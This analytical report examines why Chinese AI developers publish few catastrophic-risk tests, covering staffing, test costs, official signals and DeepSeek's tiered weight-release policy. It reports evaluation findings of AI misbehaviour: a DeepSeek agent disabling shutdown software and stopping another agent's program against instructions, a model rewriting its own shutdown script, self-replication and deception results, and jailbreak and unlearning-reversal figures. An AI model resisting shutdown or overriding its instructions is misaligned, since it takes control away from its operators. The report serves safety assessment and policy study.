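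CAICT's own testing concentrates on misuse of coding models. In its 2025 tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code needed no changes to do real harm. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to trick them and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT's report doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, although the institute's president had stressed their importance in public.

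It is less clear whether CAICT tests for loss of control. The first version of its benchmark, in April 2024, had categories for a model's appetite for power and its hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests. The 2026 round, for which companies register voluntarily, includes coding models, intelligent agents and AI smartphones.

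China also has a body that it presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job, along with advising the government, is to represent China in international discussions. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. As of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models, as UK AISI and CAISI do. Its leaders say the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship.

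So in 2025 no national institute was asking to examine Chinese developers' models for weapons risks, and an influential adviser had ranked loss of control well down the list of risks. A company that tested for neither was acting consistently with much of the official advice. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Under such regulation, the beliefs of people inside the companies matter a great deal.

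### The people who run the companies

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has made the most ambitious claims about where AI is going. Colville notes that he has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals. Zeng wants humans to keep control of recursive self-improvement and nobody to deploy superintelligence without proof that it is safe. The two men therefore disagree, at least in emphasis, about how fast to approach these technologies.

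Tang's goals are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will never be powerful enough to be dangerous. He could still think that the danger is distant or that his company will be able to manage it. But the Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that leaders at Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risk. Six months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any safety results, so a company whose leaders worry about extreme risk won't necessarily publish tests for it. The institute also found that none of the companies it graded had a credible plan for preventing loss of control, so the gap between what leaders say and what their companies do isn't unique to China.

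Other leaders have mostly talked in public about different subjects. In January 2026 Tsinghua and Z.ai hosted a summit in Beijing at which Tang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen, gave keynotes. ChinaTalk picks out three subjects from the discussion: whether China has narrowed the gap with the United States, how to sell AI to businesses, and how to get researchers to take bigger professional risks. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese researchers prefer problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable. Lin talked about how much more computing power the Americans have. ChinaTalk cut the transcript by half, so the speakers may have discussed safety in the parts it left out.

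The main source for the views of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is his closed meeting with investors in May 2026, and the published summaries cover openness, prices and computing power. There is a little more in DeepSeek's own documents. In a public explanation of how it trains its models, DeepSeek calls itself a research team dedicated to exploring artificial general intelligence and describes the risk as improper use of the model. According to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, the two dangers DeepSeek named were hallucination and abuse, which do not include loss of control.

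Alibaba's Qwen team came closest to a technical statement about the risks when it called reward hacking unavoidable. Many safety researchers fear loss of control for this reason, but the Qwen team presented reward hacking as a problem in training coding agents. An engineer can agree that it is unavoidable and still expect it to cause nothing worse than bad code.

### A different danger

Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level programs that make models run efficiently on chips at DeepSeek, published a frank personal essay about the dangers of AI on 13 September 2026, and it went viral. He expects AI to match or surpass him at this work within a year, and he says he keeps going because other companies would end his career the same way if he stopped. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he most fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes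 do with weak versions. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Liu doesn't think the stakes are small, but he thinks the danger lies in who controls the technology. He wants to give powerful AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. On this view, testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons is nearly irrelevant, or even harmful, because a bad result would give people an argument for keeping the weights private. Commenters on Chinese technology forums largely agreed with him, and some dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism.

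Liu's essay suggests that Chinese developers may rank the risks differently, with American dominance at the top and misuse of open weights further down. That explanation fits the evidence better than simple complacency, and it would also make it easier for them to release a model like V4 with a clear conscience. But Liu is one engineer, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to remove it. People who comment on a viral post are also a poor sample of Chinese AI researchers.

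Chinese commentators who take loss of control seriously share some of this suspicion. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, argues that the July incident made the risk concrete enough to test and that governments need to assess it carefully, but that individual breaches under test conditions don't prove AI is out of control. He also finds it odd that American companies warn about AI while continuing to build it, and he doesn't rule out that the warnings help them compete.

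### What their silence shows

If the heads of Chinese companies seldom warn about catastrophe, they may not be worried, or they may have reasons to keep quiet. A founder who warned that AI could escape human control would sound like Amodei, whom many of the founder's own engineers resent, and would invite questions about why he was building it and giving it away.

How much their silence shows depends on how often a worried founder would speak. Suppose that, before hearing anything, an observer thinks it equally likely that a founder is worried or not, and that a founder who isn't worried has a 5% chance of giving a public warning anyway. The chance that a silent founder is worried is then:

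| Chance that a worried founder would speak | Chance that a silent founder is worried |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why a founder's silence in China is weaker evidence that he is unconcerned than it would be in San Francisco, where warnings are common and have sometimes helped companies. If a worried founder in Hangzhou would usually keep quiet, his silence barely changes the odds that he is unconcerned. Silence should become stronger evidence once Party outlets call loss of control a real risk, because repeating the warning will then be less awkward.

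Open dismissal would be better evidence of low concern than silence. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has publicly dismissed warnings that AI threatens human survival. The heads of Chinese companies do not do so in the statements above, which is slight evidence against the idea that they consider the risks absurd.

The scientists' warnings are not good evidence of what Chinese companies believe about the risks. The companies must know about the warnings. Z.ai, for example, hosted its summit with the university where Yao, Zhang and Xue work, so its leaders could hardly have missed the statements these scientists were signing. But they could know the arguments without accepting them, just as Mistral may not share Hinton's views.

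DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the clearest statement of concern by a Chinese developer. It names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as the main dangers (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026). It also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, so being able to deceive people is distinct from being inclined to (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). DeepSeek had earlier described risk as hallucination and abuse. It may have changed its mind since then, or it may already have held these views and had no reason to publish them. The policy doesn't show which, because a company can adopt a policy for outside reasons.

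### Was being behind a good excuse?

A developer that takes catastrophic risk seriously can still argue that its own model adds little risk. If stronger models are already on sale and nothing terrible has happened, a weaker one seems unlikely to change much.

The argument was reasonable for a while. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the new reasoning models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as competitors to OpenAI's o1, which was already significantly weaker than OpenAI's next model, o3. The table follows the comparison forward, using the estimates described in earlier sections:

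| DeepSeek model | Closest American comparison | OpenAI's weapons rating for that model |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | o1 | Medium |
| V3.2, December 2025 | GPT-5, according to DeepSeek | High |
| V4, April 2026 | The frontier of August 2025, according to CAISI, when OpenAI released GPT-5 | High |

The excuse stopped applying in December 2025 by DeepSeek's own claim, and by April 2026 at the latest by CAISI's lower estimate. General ability is only a rough guide to what a model knows about pathogens, so DeepSeek could have argued that V3.2 or V4 was weaker there than its benchmarks suggested, but it would have needed a test to know that. The excuse was never very strong for biology, since even R1 had scored above the human average on a virology test.

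The view that the risks are small remained reasonable for longer in hacking. In late 2025 researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, which tests models by having them attack realistic networks with several machines and real defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex ones, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls, which filter malicious traffic. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat, according to AI Safety in China. A Chinese developer could fairly have cited that result at the time, but not by July 2026, when Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

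The excuse also depends on the stronger model being available on the same terms. OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5, but nobody controls a copy of V4 once it has been downloaded, so an open-weight model can add to the danger even if it trails the frontier by months. The more relevant question is whether it is stronger than the models people can already download.

Trailing the most capable models is hardly an excuse for saying little about loss of control, because whether an agent obeys its operators depends on its training as well as its ability. In Fangcun's October 2026 tests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software and stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions told it not to interfere. The model wasn't the world's most capable, but in the week after its release it was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies'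 models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A moderately capable agent that ignores instructions can do a lot of damage when it is used that widely.

DeepSeek's December policy keeps part of the old argument. A model that is weaker than the best open-weight models in a given area goes into the lowest of three tiers, and DeepSeek can release its weights after the applicable safety assessment, without the new ethics committee's approval, which the higher tiers need. This rule has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, because the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open-weight model. But DeepSeek has to test every model it considers releasing for download in all four risk areas, however far the model trails, because it can't assign a tier without the results.

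## Are safety teams too small to do the testing?

DeepSeek's December policy commits the company to testing every model it might release for download. According to the capacity explanation, Chinese developers publish no such tests because they can't run them. Testing would require specialists in virology, chemistry and hacking, computing power that could otherwise go to training, and access to sensitive knowledge that few people have.

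The strict version of this explanation is that a company would run the tests if it had the resources. The loose version is that it has the resources but uses them to improve the model. The loose version is probably true of most developers, but it doesn't explain why they give the tests such low priority, which depends on regulators, customers or beliefs about risk. The strict version doesn't rely on another explanation, and it predicts that a company short of resources will skip the most demanding tests but still run the easy ones.

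### What is known about staffing

Most of the available information comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose 2026 survey asked companies to name their technical safety teams and give the number of full-time staff.

| Company | Safety teams | Technical staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | One "Safety Center" | "10+" | Self-reported |
| OpenAI | Eight teams or projects, including one for dangerous-capability evaluations | No figure | Self-reported |
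| Anthropic | Several, including a frontier red team | No figure | Self-reported |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No figure | Self-reported |
| Alibaba | The Qwen team works on the model, and a company security team adds a second layer | No figure | The institute's research; no survey answer |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | None named | No figure | No survey answer |

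Z.ai is the only company in the table with a number, and its "10+" is only a minimum, so nobody can work out from these answers how much larger the American teams are.

Z.ai's description of the team's work is more informative because it lists only product safety: preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers for harmful content, and controlling what its online service does. The survey had asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from technical safety research, such as dangerous-capability evaluations. Z.ai also said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its flagship.

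Z.ai does prepare for emergencies. It reported having all five emergency measures in the survey, including a live drill, a 24-hour duty roster, and the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. These are serious commitments for a small team, but they mostly protect the hosted service, not downloaded copies.

Lack of staff doesn't explain everything that Z.ai leaves unpublished. When asked whether it had a plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, the company said it had an internal one. It said it hadn't published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and many solutions remained uncertain.

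By November 2026, Z.ai had at least some people working on catastrophic risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should assess a model before releasing its weights. Five of its contributors were from Concordia AI and the other three were from Z.ai.

DeepSeek requires its safety evaluation teams to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A company with only a handful of safety staff would find that hard, so DeepSeek either had more safety staff than it had disclosed or now has to hire them.

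### Cheap tests and expensive ones

The estimated costs below vary widely. They are based on assumed prices of $5 per million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), $150 an hour for a specialist and $40 an hour for a trial participant. Chinese wages would lower the estimates in the last two rows.

| Test | Assumed amount of work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| The 322 virology questions described earlier | Five runs, 10,000 tokens per question | About $80 |
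| PACEbench, a Chinese hacking benchmark | 18,050 steps, 50,000 tokens per step | About $4,500 |
| Expert red-teaming for biological and chemical weapons | 11 specialists, 100 hours each | About $165,000 |
| Human uplift trial in a laboratory | 100 participants, 150 hours each | About $600,000, plus laboratory costs |

The amount of work given for PACEbench is the most its rules allow, as Liu and colleagues describe them. A model gets up to five attempts in each of 32 environments, with at most 80 steps per attempt in the 17 simplest and 150 in the rest. The figure of 11 specialists is the number Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7. The other quantities are guesses. For either benchmark, an engineer's setup time would probably cost more than the computing. Even if several of the guesses are badly wrong, a human trial costs many times as much as a benchmark.

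Jailbreak prizes are one example of what companies offer for safety testing. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology questions for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The institute found that none of the nine companies, including the richest American ones, had run a human uplift trial for the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic had run trials for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by American developers, partly funded a separate laboratory trial of how much models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices. So although a lack of resources could easily explain why Chinese companies run no such trials, we can learn little about DeepSeek or China from the absence of one in DeepSeek's V4 report.

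Some safety tests need few people and little computing power. Even xAI, with no sign of a meaningful safety team, published Grok 4.1's scores on public benchmarks, including the hacking benchmark Cybench. DeepSeek published no comparable results for V4, although more than 50 of its engineers had contributed coding problems for the model's evaluation. Its training system runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once, while PACEbench, another hacking benchmark, needs at most 160 attempts. A shortage of computing power or programmers therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek published no hacking score.

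A better argument from capacity is that even a test that needs few resources can mislead if it is done badly. A model may fail a hacking task because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. OpenAI ran each of its hacking-contest challenges 16 times on GPT-5.5, and several American developers also test versions of their models that they have trained not to refuse. A small team might reasonably prefer to publish nothing rather than a falsely reassuring score. That would justify leaving out a conclusion about risk, but the company could still publish the raw score and explain how it got it, as it does for mathematics.

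Open-weight models also need a test that takes moderate resources. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate what an attacker could do by retraining the model, and to treat this as a necessary step before release. Undoing safeguards takes little work: retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Finding out how dangerous a model can become is harder, because the tester has to train it on specialist material and then judge the results. For the largest models, the retraining also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, but a small developer might well be unable to.

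The framework makes some allowance for this. Under it, a model that exceeds the best closed models should get intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them should get simplified tests. A small company with a weak model could therefore follow the framework with modest resources. V4 is hard to place on this scale because estimates of how far it trailed the frontier range from three to eight months.

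### Who in China can do the work

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which doesn't compete with the main developers for chatbot customers, has already done much of the testing that company reports leave out. The July 2025 edition of its risk report covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception, but no model crossed those for hacking or AI research.

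The February 2026 edition covered five of the areas again and tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that training a model on data that was only 1–5% bad could make it dishonest across many subjects. The hacking tests show how much detail a Chinese institute can provide. PACEbench has four kinds of task: attacking a single vulnerable machine, finding the vulnerable machines among harmless ones, moving from one machine to the next, and getting past a firewall. The score is a weighted average of the success rates, from 0 to 1.

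| Model | PACEbench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.153 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.063 |

No model completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one network and using it to reach a second. The report is inconsistent about firewalls. Its text states that no model got past one, but its results list one success out of three each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's lead over Qwen3-max shrinks from about 0.15 to 0.08.

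The report has 21 authors. That isn't directly comparable with Z.ai's "10+", because some authors may have worked on it only briefly, and the laboratory tested 13 models in several areas while a developer needs to test only its own. Still, the author count suggests that a company would need roughly a dozen capable people for this kind of testing, not hundreds.

Other groups besides the laboratory also do this testing. Researchers at Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and partner institutions have built an evaluation of frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in late November 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

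Fangcun AI's work is the best evidence of how quickly a small outside group can test a model. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, checking whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun tested the model, including earlier versions, from 4 to 25 October. DeepSeek released the final version on 17 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, so Fangcun had at most nine days to test it. Besides the shutdown failures described earlier, Fangcun found that the model was safer than earlier V4 systems in situations involving blackmail and dangerous tools. If outsiders who paid for their own computing could do this in nine days, DeepSeek could have done it before the release.

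Even with these groups, some testing skills may be hard to hire. Fangcun's published results concern an agent's behaviour. The Shanghai laboratory ran biological and chemical tests in 2025 but did not update them in its February report. The expertise therefore exists in China, but it may be too scarce for five or six companies to recruit at once.

### Safety benchmarks that lapsed

China also has safety benchmarks that nobody kept up to date. By mid-2025, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, two of the three that Jeffrey Ding checked had stalled:

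- SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, launched a safety benchmark in September 2023 and last updated it in January 2024.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, a test of how well models follow human values, in November 2023. Its code page had not changed since that December.
- CAICT, the exception, still published results every quarter, including a round on 16 models at the end of 2024.

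The two lapses seem to reflect priorities more than a lack of resources. SuperCLUE kept updating its other benchmarks about once a week. Shanghai AI Laboratory had enough staff to assess seven kinds of frontier risk by July 2025, so it seems to have moved on to harder questions. Ding himself wrote in ChinAI that "abandoned" was probably too harsh. SuperCLUE had helped build a separate security benchmark with an institute of the Ministry of Public Security in December 2024, and companies could still run the old tests themselves.

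An outdated benchmark does add work for a small team, which has to find or build a replacement. But Chinese developers routinely use international benchmarks for coding and mathematics, and Z.ai has used an American one for hacking.

### Can outside tests replace a developer's own?

If outsiders can test open-weight models this well, a developer with a small team might reasonably leave the work to them. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that independent groups would matter more as the number of developers grew, and that open weights give outsiders more to examine than closed models do. Fangcun develops products in this field, so it stands to gain from demand for outside testing, but his point about open weights is sound.

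Outside tests are an imperfect substitute, though, partly because they usually come too late. V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in the week after its release, while Fangcun was still testing it. Outsiders can publish a warning, but they can't delay a release.

Outside testers may also test the wrong version. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, where the provider's filters can affect the results. Concordia AI's figures of 40% and 12% show how large that effect can be, though the two groups ran different tests, so their numbers can't be combined. A result from the hosted service could understate what a downloaded copy would do. An outsider can avoid this by running the weights itself, as CAISI does, if it can afford the hardware.

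Outsiders also choose what to test. The February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory lists tested models from six of the seven main Chinese developers, but none from DeepSeek. A developer can at least make sure each of its own models gets tested. It also has the training logs, which would show whether a behaviour an outsider saw once had happened thousands of times before.

A middle option is to have outside specialists test a model before its release. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it offered wider access and published the weights. The developer then doesn't have to employ every specialist itself, and it can still act on any problem the testers find. But the testing delays release by a few weeks, and the company may have to deal with problems it would not otherwise have faced.

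## Did reports change after Beijing voiced concern?

Through most of 2025 and 2026, a Chinese developer could satisfy the regulator without covering weapons or loss of control in its reports. Over the same two years, China's leaders and its standards committee began to talk about these dangers. If companies publish what officials care about, their reports should have changed soon after the officials spoke.

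### What officials said and whom it bound

| Date | Signal | On catastrophic risk | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Lists AI security among possible emergencies | Government bodies |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo | Call for risk warning and emergency response | Nobody directly |
| September 2025 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Weapons knowledge and loss of human control | Nobody; it is guidance |
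| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Support for open source, with a warning about AI's advance | Nobody directly |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | The strongest models may get round safeguards and resist shutdown | Nobody; it is guidance |
| Late September 2026 | US–China agreement to hold a dialogue on AI | Talks between the governments, with a channel for AI incidents | The two governments |

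Nothing in the table required developers to run tests or publish results. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen top officials, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that China needs systems to warn of those risks and respond to emergencies. The emergency plan, which came two months earlier, mostly covers how ministries and local governments should handle a disaster, so it would affect developers mainly after something had gone wrong.

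TC260, the standards committee, came closest to naming the dangers that American developers test for. The first edition of its framework, in 2024, had already warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The second edition made preventing loss of control a principle and warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, TC260 first officially warned in Framework 3.0 that the most powerful models can bypass their protections and resist being switched off.

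Officials were encouraging developers at the same time. Singer and colleagues describe a government that talked more concretely about catastrophic risks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but also treated AI as a source of growth and urged people to adopt it. Xi gave both messages in one speech in July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and developers could have taken either one from it. The Wire China reported that he told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and then warned about how AI was advancing.

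In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that China's leaders loosen the rules and use technology to create growth when they feel technologically behind, and reassert control when they feel strong. R1 made them feel strong, which favored control, but the economy was weak, which favored looser rules. Singer and Sheehan say these two influences had not conflicted since 2017. Their theory makes some official concern after R1 unsurprising. But the control they describe is largely ideological, and more of it would make companies test their models on more political questions without affecting whether anyone tests for nerve agent risks.

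### After the 2025 signals

A binding rule did prompt DeepSeek to publish a document in 2025. On 1 September, the day China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, DeepSeek published an explanation of its training methods that named hallucination and abuse as risks. Chow noted that Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry at the time. The explanation didn't mention loss of control, which the labelling rules didn't cover.

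Framework 2.0 came out two weeks later and had no comparable effect. DeepSeek released V3.2 eleven weeks after the framework, with no documented safety testing. The V4 report followed in April 2026 without a safety section. In June, 14 months after Xi's remarks to the Politburo, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any safety results.

Companies may have changed what they tested without changing what they published. DeepSeek reportedly completed a risk evaluation, which became news in the same month as Framework 2.0, but Chang and Hsiao could not give details of its scope or timing. DeepSeek could have done it in response to Xi or planned it before he spoke.

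Companies may also have responded slowly. A company that decided in mid-2025 to take biological risk seriously would have had to find specialists and write test questions, and might have had no results to publish until late 2026. The delay is harder to explain for hacking tests, because a company can run a public benchmark in days. Chinese developers were already running such benchmarks and publishing the scores as a measure of ability.

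### What changed in late 2026

Z.ai was the first of the main developers to act. On 14 August 2026 it warned that GLM-5.3 was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks. This was four weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai and a month before TC260 published Framework 3.0. In late September Alibaba published its comparison of models that try to leave their sandboxes. By October ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot had limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

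*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. A company can't know that it has reduced an ability without measuring it before and after, or at least against a comparable model, so both companies very probably have hacking scores, whether or not they publish them. How much protection the reduction gives depends on how hard it is to train the ability back in, which anyone with the weights can try. This takes much more work if the developer left the relevant material out of training, as Moonshot says it did, than if it only taught the model to refuse, because the attacker has to supply the missing material.

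The Indian business newspaper Mint reported that Moonshot was conducting a review after researchers got its Kimi agent models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Moonshot was responding to a finding that outsiders had made public rather than reporting its own, and the episode doesn't show whether it had tested for such answers before release.

According to *Mint*, a basic difference between the two countries is that China's government imposes many AI safeguards, while American companies adopt theirs voluntarily. This is true of safeguards on content, but for catastrophic risk the situation at the end of 2026 was nearly the reverse. California law required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, while no Chinese rule required Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek to take the steps described here.

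DeepSeek seems to have changed its practice before it changed its public documents. Fangcun, the Beijing testing group, found substantial safety improvements in DeepSeek's 4.1 model over earlier ones, and the model matched or nearly matched leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. DeepSeek released the final version of that model on 17 October, about seven weeks before it released its policy.

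DeepSeek also commissioned the Concordia AI evaluation in which a model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, as 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Concordia published the evaluation on 25 November. If the number in the model's name, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, is a date, people had been using that version for 15 weeks by then. Still, this was the first time DeepSeek had arranged for anyone to publish test results on all of these risks for one of its models.

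### How DeepSeek's policy works

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, a 12-page document, in the transparency section of its website. DeepSeek writes that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced general-purpose models may already be able to cause large-scale harm. It calls this "systemic risk" or "frontier risk", and it concentrates on four areas:

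- Cyberattacks, where AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.
- Chemical and biological risks, for instance when a model helps someone design or develop a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, in which AI changes people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This includes models that copy or improve themselves.

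For these risks, DeepSeek plans to test whether the model can cause the harm, whether it tends to do so, and whether the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns it a level.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
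|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, risk reduction, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, approval by the committee, and an internally documented safety margin |

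A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the analysis can't show a margin, DeepSeek does not release the weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets a model's level separately for each risk area, regardless of the model's general ranking. A model could therefore trail its competitors in most subjects and still be L3 for hacking.

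According to Exame, DeepSeek's approval to offer a model through its website or API doesn't cover releasing the weights. To release them, the company has to test the model in all four areas with its service's filters switched off, whatever the level. DeepSeek could sell access to an L3 model while withholding the weights. By its founder's account of the business, that would cost it little money.

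The ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts (刘). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

### How the levels move

The levels are relative, so they shift when other companies release models. Z.ai's own figures on ExploitBench, the test of turning flaws into working attacks, can illustrate this. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Suppose that DeepSeek relied on this benchmark alone and took these two as its reference points:

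- A new DeepSeek model that scored 50% would be L1.
- One that scored 65% would be L2.
- One that scored 80% would be L3.

If a competitor then released the weights of a model that scored 70%, the model at 65% would become L1. It would be as useful to an attacker as before, but DeepSeek could publish it without the committee's approval. DeepSeek can point out that an attacker could use the competitor's model instead, but that defence has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss.

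The upper boundary moves as well. If American companies keep releasing stronger closed models, DeepSeek can publish stronger weights without reaching L3. If they slow down while DeepSeek continues, more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3. In late November 2026, a slowdown was a real possibility. 刘 reports that OpenAI had described pausing internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. A slowdown by American companies would make DeepSeek's policy stricter, as long as DeepSeek uses their closed models as its reference.

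Most other developers' policies use fixed thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it examined in August 2024 named abilities that would trigger stronger protection, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or replicating autonomously. These thresholds don't change when a competitor releases a model, but they are harder to write because someone has to decide how much help is too much. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as fixed thresholds, but L1 models don't have to go through the red-line analysis.

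### What is missing from it

DeepSeek gives no numerical limits. It bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. ChinaTechNews points out that the company doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. If DeepSeek released an L3 model, outsiders would know that someone at the company had written down a margin, but not how large it was or what test it was based on.

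The committee's members come from the company's own teams, some of which will want the model released. DeepSeek's rule that evaluators stay organisationally separate from release managers helps a little, but no outsider has a vote on the committee. The policy also gives the public no way to learn whether the committee has overruled a test result.

But this kind of vagueness is normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found commitments so loose that readers couldn't predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. DeepSeek's summary might well score near the median. It is more specific than many on the release of weights, which developers of closed models can mostly ignore.

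The policy may also have placed no burden on DeepSeek at first. V4.1 Flash trailed GLM-5.3 on a general index that autumn. General scores are an unreliable guide to particular risks, but if the same ranking held in each risk area, V4.1 Flash would have been L1 throughout, and the new rules would not have required it to go to the committee. The rules would start to affect DeepSeek when it released something better than the best open-weight model, which it hopes to do.

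### Why one change can't identify its cause

*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* says the policy resulted directly from a change in Chinese attitudes, which it attributes to AI agents and Framework 3.0. 刘 and 程 discuss the policy alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to slow down. All three rely on the order of events, which is also consistent with several other causes.

Suppose the change in a company's openness, Δ, is the sum of five effects:

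Δ = S + F + I + T + C

Five influences may have changed the reports: official signals, models nearing the frontier, incidents at American companies, outside tests, and pressure from investors and foreign customers. Most were weak in early 2026, and all five were strong by December. Comparing reports from before and after therefore measures the total change, but not how much each influence contributed. The result would be the same whether official signals caused all of the change or none of it.

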